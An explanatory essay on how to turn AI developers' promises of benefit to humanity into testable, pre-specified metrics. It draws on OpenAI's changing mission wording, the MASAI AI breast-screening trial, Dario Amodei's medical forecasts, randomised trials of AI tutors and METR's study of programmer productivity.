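# Metrics of success for advanced AI: turning claims of benefit to humanity into measurable outcomes

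## What AI developers promise and what a metric is

The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence say that their work will benefit humanity. Here, a metric of success is a measurement that would help someone outside those companies judge whether it has. Most of the methods for finding such measurements are older than the technology. Evaluators of foreign aid and public health have spent decades learning to distinguish programmes that are merely active from those that help people, and psychologists have spent even longer measuring things that cannot be observed directly.

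### The promises

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in its Charter that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, states that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

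An outsider could not check any of these three statements as written. "Humanity" includes everyone, so an evaluator has no particular group to examine. Read strictly, a promise to benefit "all of humanity" fails if one person ends up worse off, but read loosely, as a claim about the total, it holds even if a billion people lose, as long as others gain more. None of the statements gives an amount of benefit or a year by which it should arrive. Anthropic's "long-term" makes the timing harder to pin down, because a disappointing decade is compatible with a good century. *Making AI systems you can rely on*, a page about Anthropic's values, also commits the company to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". Maximising presupposes a quantity that can be larger or smaller, and the page gives no unit for it.

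Mission statements are short, and it would be unfair to expect a target inside one. A hospital's mission rarely has one either. The fairer test is whether the numbers turn up somewhere else, and they do, though attached to other things:

- OpenAI's Charter contains a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. That is a threshold and a time limit, for building AGI.
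- Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's plan of June 2026, give one target date. By March 2028, they believe, AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research.
- Anthropic has promised a fund for public benefit no less than 5% of the company's stock, and the founders say they will give away 80% of their wealth, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Those are exact figures for money going in.
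- Google DeepMind speaks of technologies that could "improve billions of people's lives", which is at least a head count, but without a date or any sign of what would count as an improvement.

Under the Charter, OpenAI will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the same outcome. This is generous, but it also means that OpenAI could count a good result from almost any AI company as its own success.

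### How the wording changed

The OpenAI nonprofit must describe its mission in its annual US tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording for every year from 2016 to 2024. In 2016, OpenAI aimed to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", unconstrained by any need to make money, and wanted to share its plans openly. It dropped the passage about openness in 2018 and the words "as a whole" in 2020. In 2021, it changed "most likely to benefit" humanity to "benefits" humanity, removing the hedge. Its aim also changed from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it. OpenAI added the word "safely" in 2022.

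OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 gives the same mission as the year before. The 2024 return, which chief executive Sam Altman signed in November 2025, shortens it to one sentence: the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, writing in Claims Journal (2026), pointed out that the loss of "safely" coincided with OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business increasingly focused on profit. The two did coincide, but the deletion is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI still writes of AI that "safely benefits humanity" later in the same 2024 return, in a passage about its new safety committee.

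Another deletion matters more for measuring benefit. In 2016, and again in 2023, OpenAI promised benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", but its 2024 mission has no such clause. That clause came closest to being checkable, since an evaluator can compare how gains fall across countries or income groups, although "as possible" gives OpenAI room to excuse an uneven distribution. Elsewhere, Altman and Pachocki still write of working to ensure that the gains are widely shared.

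Anthropic's wording has changed less. Willison (2026) also looked at the company's certificates of incorporation, the founding documents it files with Delaware. In 2021 Anthropic's stated benefit was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later certificates, up to 2024, all use "long term benefit of humanity" instead, as does the 2026 share filing. The change may only be tidier drafting, but it removed the references to culture, society and technology, which had given an evaluator three places to start looking.

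### Indicators, constructs and proxies

An indicator, or "metric" in everyday language, is a quantity that somebody measures, such as the number of cancers a clinic detects or people's ratings of their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. A construct is something we want to know about but cannot measure directly, such as health or flourishing. "Benefit to humanity" is an unusually broad construct.

A proxy is an indicator that people use in place of a construct, or in place of a later outcome that they cannot wait for. For example, a small hospital that wants to know how well it treats sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may see too few deaths a year to learn much from counting them. So it records how many minutes pass before a patient gets antibiotics. The number of minutes is the indicator, survival is the later outcome it stands in for, and health is the construct behind both.

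How good a proxy is depends on what it stands in for. The number of visits to a clinic is a decent proxy for how hard the staff work but a nearly useless one for the health of the district, because visits go up both when more people can reach a doctor and when more people fall ill.

### From money spent to lives changed

Evaluators arrange indicators along a results chain, the sequence from what goes into a programme to the lasting change it produces. Suppose a company builds an AI triage tool for rural clinics. A nurse enters a patient's symptoms and vital signs, and the tool warns her if the patient needs urgent hospital care. The tool and its figures are invented.

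| Stage | What it covers | The triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What goes in | $2 million, old patient records, computing time, nurses' hours |
| Activities | What people do with the inputs | Engineers build the tool; trainers visit 40 clinics |
| Outputs | What the programme produces or delivers | 60,000 assessments in a year, with 3,000 urgent warnings |
| Outcomes | Changes in people's lives or in the environment | Fewer deaths; some needless journeys |
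| Impact | The change that lasts | A lower death rate in the district ten years on |

In a results chain, "impact" means the lasting change at the end, though economists also use the word for any effect a programme causes, however brief.

Each step down the table depends on things outside the developer's control, and the numbers can shrink quickly. Say that 1,200 of the 3,000 warnings concern patients who are in danger. The nurses would have recognised 1,000 of those without help, which leaves 200 whom only the tool caught. The roads are bad and the district has one ambulance, so only 90 of the 200 reach the hospital in time. Prompt treatment saves one in ten of them. The tool has therefore saved nine lives, and up to 1,800 people who were in no danger may have made a long, unnecessary journey.

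The company could truthfully announce that its AI had assessed 60,000 rural patients. That figure is an output, and it is the easiest number in the chain to collect because the software logs it automatically. To find out who survived, someone has to follow up with the patients.

Real companies also mostly report activities and outputs when they describe the good they do. OpenAI's 2024 tax return lists accomplishments that include about $7.6 million in grants, an early showing of the video model Sora, free access to a model called o1-mini, a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and two papers on red teaming (the practice of attacking a system to find its faults). Some of these may have done a great deal of good, but the list contains no figure for a change in anybody's life. The form requires grants and expenses in that section, so OpenAI was partly reporting what the tax authority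 asked for.

The other two companies do no better on this test. Google DeepMind's account of its history lists systems that beat champions at board games and predicted the structures of proteins. It credits the protein work with a new wave of progress in biology, which is a step towards an outcome, but gives no count of patients or treatments. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's public benefit disclosures describe effort rather than results.

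AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026) relays a New York Times report on a newer tax filing. A charity with $167 billion could change many lives, but assets are an input, and even very large ones don't show whether it has done so.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

When a company says its AI is succeeding, it may mean that the system has become more capable, that more people use it, that it produces economic value, or that it makes lives better. Companies' mission statements are about making lives better, but the evidence companies offer is usually about capability, use or economic value, none of which guarantees better lives.

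Capability is what a system can do. OpenAI's Charter loosely defines the technology, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it doesn't define the benefit. A more capable system helps only where a lack of capability was holding people back. In the clinics, an upgrade that caught 300 overlooked patients instead of 200 would save four or five more lives a year. A second ambulance that got 180 of the original 200 to hospital would save nine more, without any change to the software. Capability can also lead to harms that a test of the system alone would miss. Chakravorti mentions a Polish doctor whose skills eroded through over-reliance on an algorithm.

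Use means how many people a system reaches and how often. People use things because they help, but also out of habit or because an employer insists. The nurses might consult the triage tool for every patient because the health authority counts their logins. The user is also often not the person whose life the system affects. In another of Chakravorti's cases, a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged a person in the Netherlands. The usage figures would include whoever ran the algorithm, perhaps as a satisfied customer, but not the person it flagged.

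Economic value measures what people will pay, or what a system adds to production. It weights people by their money, so a small convenience for a rich patient can count for more than a poor patient's survival. It can also leave out harm to people outside the sale, or to workers whose pay does not make up for it. Chakravorti's example is a Kenyan content moderator with the traumatic job of labelling toxic material.

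These cases come from a register of AI harms that Chakravorti compiled with the charity Oxfam. They show that capability, use and revenue can all rise while particular people end up worse off. They cannot show that AI does more damage than good, because the register lists only harms.

Capability and sales are still some evidence of benefit. A tool that cannot do anything will not help anyone, and if people who understand a product keep paying for it, they presumably find it worth having. That inference is reasonable when buyers are well informed, are free to stop, and bear any costs or harms themselves, but someone has to check those conditions in each case.

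OpenAI's 2026 plan shows how easily different kinds of claim get mixed together. Altman and Pachocki set three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy whose gains are widely shared, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. These are mainly goals of capability, economic value and access. They expect that getting this right will achieve OpenAI's mission. They may be right, but this is a prediction about the end of the results chain. They also argue that electricity made lives better, noting that the average lifespan had risen by about 23 years by the end of the twentieth century, in significant part through advances that electrification supported. That figure gives the size of an outcome over a period, and the plan has no such figure for AI.

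### Whether to measure at all

Measurement matters because without it a company can call any result a success. The experts Ortutay interviewed said that Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. The mission statements of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are no stricter. One of those experts, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, doubts that people immersed in Silicon Valley would even ask the right questions about public benefit.

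Sceptics answer that what matters most is hard to measure. Nobody has a good unit for dignity, friendship or political freedom, so a company that manages by numbers will gradually favour whatever it can count. Worse, an indicator tends to stop reflecting the goal once people treat it as a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

The sceptic's objection is strong against any single figure for "benefit to humanity", but much weaker against a count of how many patients with sepsis reach a hospital in time. A district's health authority could use that count to help decide whether to keep paying for the triage tool, even though the count doesn't measure whether the district is flourishing.

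## Stating a claim of benefit before the results are in

If a health authority wants to judge the triage tool by a count, it has to agree with the developer on what to count and what number would be disappointing before any nurse uses the tool. Once the results are in, both sides have reasons to prefer one way of counting over another. Pre-specification means fixing the indicator, the comparison, the threshold and the date before anyone knows the results.

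### The parts of a testable claim

A testable claim has eight parts. Here they are for "the tool saves lives", again with invented figures.

| Part | The triage claim | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Everyone the nurses assess at the 40 clinics | The developer reports only on clinics that did well |
| Indicator | Deaths from any cause within 30 days of the visit | "Saves lives" turns into "speeds up assessments" |
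| Baseline | 300 such deaths last year | Nobody knows how large the problem was to begin with |
| Comparison | 40 similar clinics without the tool | The tool gets the credit for a mild winter |
| Threshold | At least nine fewer deaths a year | Any improvement counts, however small or costly |
| Date | The year ending 31 December 2028 | A bad result is always too early |
| Assessor | The health authority, using the death register | The developer marks its own work |
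| Failure | Fewer than nine, and the authority stops paying | A poor result becomes a "promising" one |

The indicator needs more detail than one cell of a table suggests. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) breaks an indicator into five elements. In one of its examples, the domain is blood pressure, the measurement is the systolic reading from a monitor worn during the day, the metric is the change from the start of the trial, the method of aggregation is the mean across patients, and the time point is two months. Someone who writes down only "blood pressure" can still choose later between day and night readings, or between two months and twelve.

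The choice of comparison group can change the size of the claimed benefit even when the indicator stays the same. In a recent Swedish trial, women who had AI-supported breast screening had 1.55 interval cancers (cancers found between screening visits) per 1,000. In the Australian state of New South Wales, the rate with digital mammography was 2.84 per 1,000 screens, according to *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography*. Comparing those two rates gives a 45% reduction. Compared with Swedish women screened at the same time without AI, the reduction was 12%, which may be due to chance.

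Naming a failing result is useful even when there is a threshold, because people are good at explaining disappointment away. *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials* describes seven common responses among researchers whose trials find no effect or a harmful one. They include leaving the results unpublished, running spurious subgroup analyses, and predicting that the benefit will appear later, which any company that promises a long-term benefit can do for decades.

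A claim can have all eight parts and still set a threshold too small to distinguish from chance. Nine lives a year, the number the triage tool saved in the earlier example, would be such a threshold. A yearly count that averages 300 will differ from that average by more than 17 in about one year out of three by chance alone, and the count at the comparison clinics will vary too. A tool that really saves nine lives a year would therefore often seem to have saved none. The authority could add clinics, wait several years, or pick an indicator that a working tool would change more, such as the number of dangerously ill patients who reach hospital in time.

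### What changed when researchers had to commit themselves

Suppose a drug has no effect, and researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes with the usual statistical test, which gives a false alarm one time in 20. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Half of the false alarms suggest harm, so the chance of at least one that suggests a benefit is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can therefore report a success for a useless drug about 40% of the time without falsifying data.

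In heart research, some treatments may have looked beneficial because researchers could choose the main outcome after seeing the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements that a US government institute had funded. In the 30 trials published before 2000, researchers had not declared a primary outcome, the main result for judging the treatment, in a public register before publication, and 17 of these trials found a significant benefit on that outcome. In the 25 published from 2000 onwards, researchers had declared one, and only two trials found a significant benefit on it. However, 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so they might have looked about as successful as the earlier trials if researchers had been free to choose the outcome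 afterwards.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. They found that researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods, so a shift to more effective comparison treatments is an unlikely explanation. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less benefit for a new drug to add, and the institute had become more directly involved in running the trials.

In their tables, 10 of the 17 early successes were on measurements such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which are usually easier to change than the number of deaths. Only four of the later trials used such a measurement as the primary outcome. This difference cannot fully explain the drop in successes, because successes also fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among trials whose primary outcome was death or an event such as a stroke.

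Registration also does little good if nobody compares the register with the publication. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the reported outcomes of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. It found discrepancies in 58. Researchers had added 365 outcomes without saying so, an average of 5.4 per trial. The figure of 58 overstates the problem, since one missing secondary outcome counted as a discrepancy, but researchers left out a primary outcome in 13 trials. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter.

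Other samples give lower but still substantial figures for primary outcomes alone. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* found a changed primary outcome in 130 of 389 trials. In stomach and liver research, *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285, most often a different time of assessment.

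Outcome switching, which means changing the outcomes a trial set out to measure, is a problem only when researchers don't disclose it, since they may have good reasons for the change. Goldacre and colleagues counted every openly declared change as correct reporting, and they disclosed the two outcomes they added at the end of their own study.

### A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. That takes a lot of time, many countries are short of breast radiologists, and the two readers still miss some cancers. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could safely take over part of the work.

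*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. A computer randomly assigned women at four Swedish screening sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more. The radiologists knew which group they were reading, so they rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

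The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, and the researchers decided in advance how to judge it. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, a copy of the public registration, the trial would succeed if the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than the rate without it. The researchers would call AI superior only if the rate with AI was lower and the difference was both statistically and clinically significant.

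This kind of trial, called a non-inferiority trial, tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. It makes sense when the new method has another advantage, which here was less reading for radiologists. The 20% margin is a value judgement. At the control group's rate, it would allow about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women. A hospital short of radiologists might accept that, while a woman waiting for her result might prefer a smaller margin.

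The researchers also set a safety limit. After 80,000 women, they would check how many cancers the radiologists were finding, and they could stop the trial if the AI group's rate was 3 per 1,000 or lower. The rate was 6.1, and the trial continued.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload for all the women. Counting the interval cancers took two more years of follow-up, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the result.

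| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, and the false-positive rate was about the same in both groups. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time this saved, but they estimated from the interim figures that it came to 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour.

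The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are roughly consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial passed its test because 18% is below the registered margin of 20%. It would have failed with a margin of 15%, so researchers who could set the margin after seeing the data could choose whether the trial passed.

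AI did not meet the test for superiority, because the interval includes 1, the value for no difference. The publicity suggested otherwise. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news text from The Lancet, reports that AI support reduces cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026), from the company that makes Transpara, also puts the 12% in its headline. Twelve per cent is the best single estimate, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction "nonsignificant". The researchers can now claim the benefit they registered, which is that AI nearly halved the reading without an unacceptable rise in missed cancers.

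### From cancers found to deaths prevented

The trial's most striking number, the 29% rise in the detection rate, is a proxy for benefit. Finding a cancer helps a woman only if it would have harmed her and earlier treatment improves her outcome. Some tumours, especially low-grade ones that have not spread from where they began, would never have harmed her. Doctors call finding such tumours overdiagnosis, and treating them does harm.

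The AI group had 68 of these unspread, or in situ, cancers and the control group had 45. Hernström and colleagues found that about half of the increase was in the highest grade and none in the lowest, which is reassuring. But in groups of almost equal size, radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, and the women they screened had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, the other 65 might have been found at a later screening, in which case AI found them early, or they might never have been found. Later rounds should help to settle this, because if AI is mostly finding cancers early, there should be fewer left to find next time.

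Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, has the same weakness. It rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, a statistically significant difference. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and interval cancers, so with AI it was 338 ÷ (338 + 82). If AI had found its 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78%. A program could therefore have produced most of the improvement even if all the extra tumours it found were harmless.

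Counting interval cancers comes closer to measuring what matters, because these cancers have grown enough for a doctor to diagnose them between screening visits and generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that their rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". In medicine, a "surrogate endpoint" is a measure that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive.

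An increase in detection does not always bring a matching fall in interval cancers. In *Interval breast cancer rates for tomosynthesis vs mammography population screening*, Libesman, Li and colleagues (2024) pooled ten studies of tomosynthesis, a newer form of breast X-ray that reduces overlapping tissue in the image. Tomosynthesis raised detection by 42%, while interval cancers fell by 16%, with a confidence interval that included no change. When the team kept only studies that compared women from the same place and time, the fall was 28% and statistically significant. The restriction was sensible, but they made it after the fact, so the finding is more a reason for another study than a firm result.

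Even a well-regarded surrogate can be misleading. Doctors lower LDL cholesterol to prevent heart disease. The drug torcetrapib lowered it, but patients who took torcetrapib with a standard cholesterol drug died at a rate 58% higher than those on the standard drug alone, according to figures in *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints*. Such a reversal seems less likely in breast screening, because an interval cancer is itself a serious illness and not just a chemical in the blood.

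MASAI does not show whether AI prevents deaths. The researchers did not make deaths an outcome, the two-year follow-up is too short, and the trial is too small. If half of the 93 women with interval cancers in the control group eventually died of them, a 12% cut would mean five or six fewer deaths among some 53,000 women, too few to distinguish from chance. The findings also come from one AI program, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists at a single Swedish unit. Claims about other programs, or about countries where radiologists have less practice, would need separate tests.

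### Rewriting a sweeping forecast

Few claims of benefit start out as specific as MASAI's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He calls his predictions guesses and expects many details to be wrong, so it would be unfair to hold them to the standard of a registered trial. But they are far more concrete than a typical company mission statement, and specific enough to show what they still lack as measurable claims.

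One gap in the claim is the starting date. The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives, which Amodei defines as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Amodei thought it could arrive as early as 2026. A later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, still says it may be one or two years away, or much further off. Unless someone decides when the period began, nobody can say when it has ended. An outside panel could decide, or Amodei could pick a date. Suppose the period starts on 1 January 2027.

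A testable claim also needs to specify how much progress is promised. Fifty years of progress in ten is a fivefold speed-up, while a hundred years in five is twentyfold. The weakest version is the fairest test, because if it fails, the stronger ones fail too. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. Fifty years at that pace would cut today's rate by 64% (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), and a hundred years would cut it by 87%. But he also writes that reductions of 95% or more "seem possible", which would take almost 150 years at 2% a year. The essay therefore contains at least two thresholds for cancer, and anyone testing the claim has to choose one.

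Here are three candidates, all with a deadline at the end of 2036.

| Indicator | Success | At the old pace | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer death rate, adjusted for age | 64% below the 2026 level | 18% below | Many who die in 2036 will have fallen ill before the new treatments existed |
| New cases of Alzheimer's disease in a registered trial of a preventive treatment | Half as many as with a placebo | No clear trend to extend | A treatment invented in 2033 has three years to prove itself |
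| US life expectancy at birth | Up by 17 years | Up by 3 or 4 years | Slower ageing in 40-year-olds would barely show by 2036 |

The figures come from Amodei's remark that life expectancy rose from about 40 years to about 75 over the twentieth century. Using them is a generous reading of his claim, since his essay forecasts a doubling to 150. Much of the twentieth-century gain came from fewer children dying, which rich countries cannot repeat. Amodei says researchers may most need reliable biological markers of ageing, so that they don't have to wait decades for results. Such markers would be surrogate endpoints and would carry the same risk that torcetrapib illustrates.

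Cancer deaths are the best test of the three because doctors and registrars already record them for other purposes. The death rate would have to fall by almost 10% every year to meet the target. Amodei could reasonably object that the forecast is about discoveries, and that a cure approved in 2035 would save few people by 2036. Moving the deadline to 2041 would answer that objection, if Amodei moved it now rather than in 2036. A critic could object to measuring only the United States, since a cure that only rich countries can afford would be a limited benefit to humanity. Even a 64% fall would not by itself show that AI had caused it.

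Amodei's claim could also fail despite one of the great achievements in the history of public health. If the rate fell by 40% in ten years, medicine would have made 25 years of progress in that time, which is still less than he predicted. He could avoid this problem by registering several thresholds and saying what reaching each one would mean.

### Benefits that nobody expected

Defenders of AI can object that nobody can list the benefits of a general-purpose technology in advance. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. If an evaluator had required them to register the benefits they expected in 1990, they would have left out the main one, gene editing.

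Pre-specification allows new claims to be added, so the objection applies only to lists that are closed to additions. When an unexpected benefit turns up, someone can register it as a new claim and judge it on data collected afterwards. In the MASAI trial, for example, women in the AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive types, compared with 59 in the control group. Gommers and colleagues reported this only as a description of the data. The next trial could make the number of these cancers its primary outcome, with a threshold, and test whether the difference recurs.

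One problem with this reply is that by the time someone registers a new claim, the technology may have spread so widely that nobody is left to compare its users with. The company also has little reason to register unpleasant surprises, so outsiders need to be able to register harms. The register also has to keep claims that fail. If each of 40 useless products had a 1 in 20 chance of passing its test by luck, about two would pass, and a company that announced only those two would appear to have a perfect record.

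The objection also doesn't apply to benefits that companies have already predicted. Amodei, for example, named a disease, a percentage and a period of years. To make the prediction testable, he would still have to add a country, a start date and someone else to measure the result.

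## Compared with what: showing that AI caused the benefit

Even if the US cancer death rate fell as fast as Amodei forecasts, we could not credit AI with the whole drop, because the rate was already falling. An AI system's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the system, which is called the counterfactual. Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual, so they have to find a stand-in for it, and a poor one can make a useless system look excellent.

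### Measuring an effect

Four invented pupils are about to take a maths test. Each has two possible scores, one with an AI tutor and one without.

| Pupil | Without the tutor | With the tutor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80 | 82 | 2 |
| Ben | 70 | 74 | 4 |
| Carla | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| Dev | 40 | 44 | 4 |

Statisticians write Yᵢ(1) for pupil i's score with the tutor and Yᵢ(0) for the score without it. For N pupils, the average treatment effect (ATE) is:

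ATE = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

Here it is (2 + 4 + 6 + 4) ÷ 4, or 4 points.

In a real school each pupil either has the tutor or doesn't, so a researcher sees only one of the two scores. Suppose the tutor is optional and only Ada and Ben sign up. They average 78 with it, while Carla and Dev average 45 without it. The gap between users and non-users is 33 points, but the tutor produced only 3 of them. The other 30 are selection bias, because Ada and Ben would have scored that much higher than Carla and Dev even without the tutor.

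Randomisation deals with this by taking the choice away from the pupils. If the researcher draws two of the four names from a hat, there are six possible draws, and the gap between users and non-users, averaged over all six, is exactly 4. A single draw can still be badly wrong, with a gap as low as −25 or as high as +33. Assigning a large number of pupils makes such large errors unlikely, but when researchers assign whole classes or teachers, they need many classes or teachers, not just many pupils.

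Where researchers cannot randomise, they use weaker comparisons. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that a school district in Arizona gave to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The nonprofit that commissioned the study equated this with about three extra months of learning. But, as in the example of Ada and Ben, the pupils who practised more may have been keener on maths.

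A before-and-after comparison avoids comparing people who are keen to use AI with people who are reluctant, but it can't separate the effect of AI from that of everything else that changed in the meantime. *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* (2024) compared the grades of a class that used AI tutors with those of a class from a different year that did not. Significantly more students passed in the class with the tutors, but those students may also have had an easier exam or known more when they started.

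In a natural experiment, circumstances, not researchers, determine who gets AI first. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses the different dates on which 718 firms adopted AI coding tools. It compares the change at a firm after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted, a method called difference-in-differences. This controls for lasting differences between firms and for anything that affected all of them alike, such as a recession, but the result is still biased if firms adopted AI just when their work was about to speed up anyway.

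### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, seem to disagree. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* reports a trial in junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the learning website Khan Academy, in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, tested a study assistant at the University of Maryland.

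| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Maths lessons in 12 schools | Remedial maths sessions in 18 schools | University courses in many subjects |
| Units assigned at random | 48 classrooms | 53 year groups | 30 instructors |
| Comparison | Ordinary lessons | Ordinary remedial teaching, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
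| Length | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 on a maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a maths test | −0.37 on final grades between sections of the same course |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile, although the confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Google trained the teachers of both groups in the same way before assigning the classrooms, so the training cannot explain the difference. But the pupils with Gemini also worked in pairs on tablets or computers, in structured lessons, while the comparison classrooms carried on as usual. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of Gemini and these other changes. Google acknowledges this and calls the teachers' part as essential as the technology. Pupils who started out stronger gained more, and the trend implies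 an effect of only about 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below the average.

In Tennessee, Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was a modest success compared with ordinary remedial teaching. But Oreopoulos and Low also compared the gains with earlier estimates of what pupils learn per hour on Khan Academy without AI, and found them similar. They conclude that the test results can be explained without the AI tutor. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. In a companion experiment in the same district, the researchers randomised access to an AI tutor. AI help improved accuracy on the next question, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and imprecisely estimated.

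In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder emphasises a larger estimate from the same trial, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations from a full year of active participation. That estimate is legitimate, but a district that introduces the programme should expect the lower average, because some pupils leave the remedial sessions partway through. The programme may still be good value at about $15 per pupil per year. A school can reasonably buy it without knowing whether the AI contributed to the gain, but someone who claims that AI is transforming education needs to know.

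In the Maryland study, average grades across all courses were 0.29 standard deviations lower with access to the assistant, though this estimate falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever used it. If only users were harmed, their grades would have to have fallen by about two standard deviations on average (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to move a middling student almost to the bottom of the class. An effect that large is hard to believe, since many users opened the chatbot only once.

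Having the assistant may have led instructors to run their courses differently. Or the instructors who received it may have marked more strictly, which can easily happen by chance with only 30 instructors. Students without the assistant could presumably still use ChatGPT, so the trial compared an official chatbot with unofficial ones more than with no chatbot.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a larger trial, in which instructors built AI tools for their own classes and their students did better in supervised exams. The trial included 7,200 students over three semesters, so it is better evidence than the Maryland trial on whether AI can help at university, but it provides little evidence about the ready-made assistant that Maryland tested.

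### Programmers who felt faster

When people are asked whether AI helps them, they have to guess how they would have done without it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that people can guess badly. In early 2025, it recruited experienced open-source programmers, had them list their upcoming tasks, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers thought it had made them faster.

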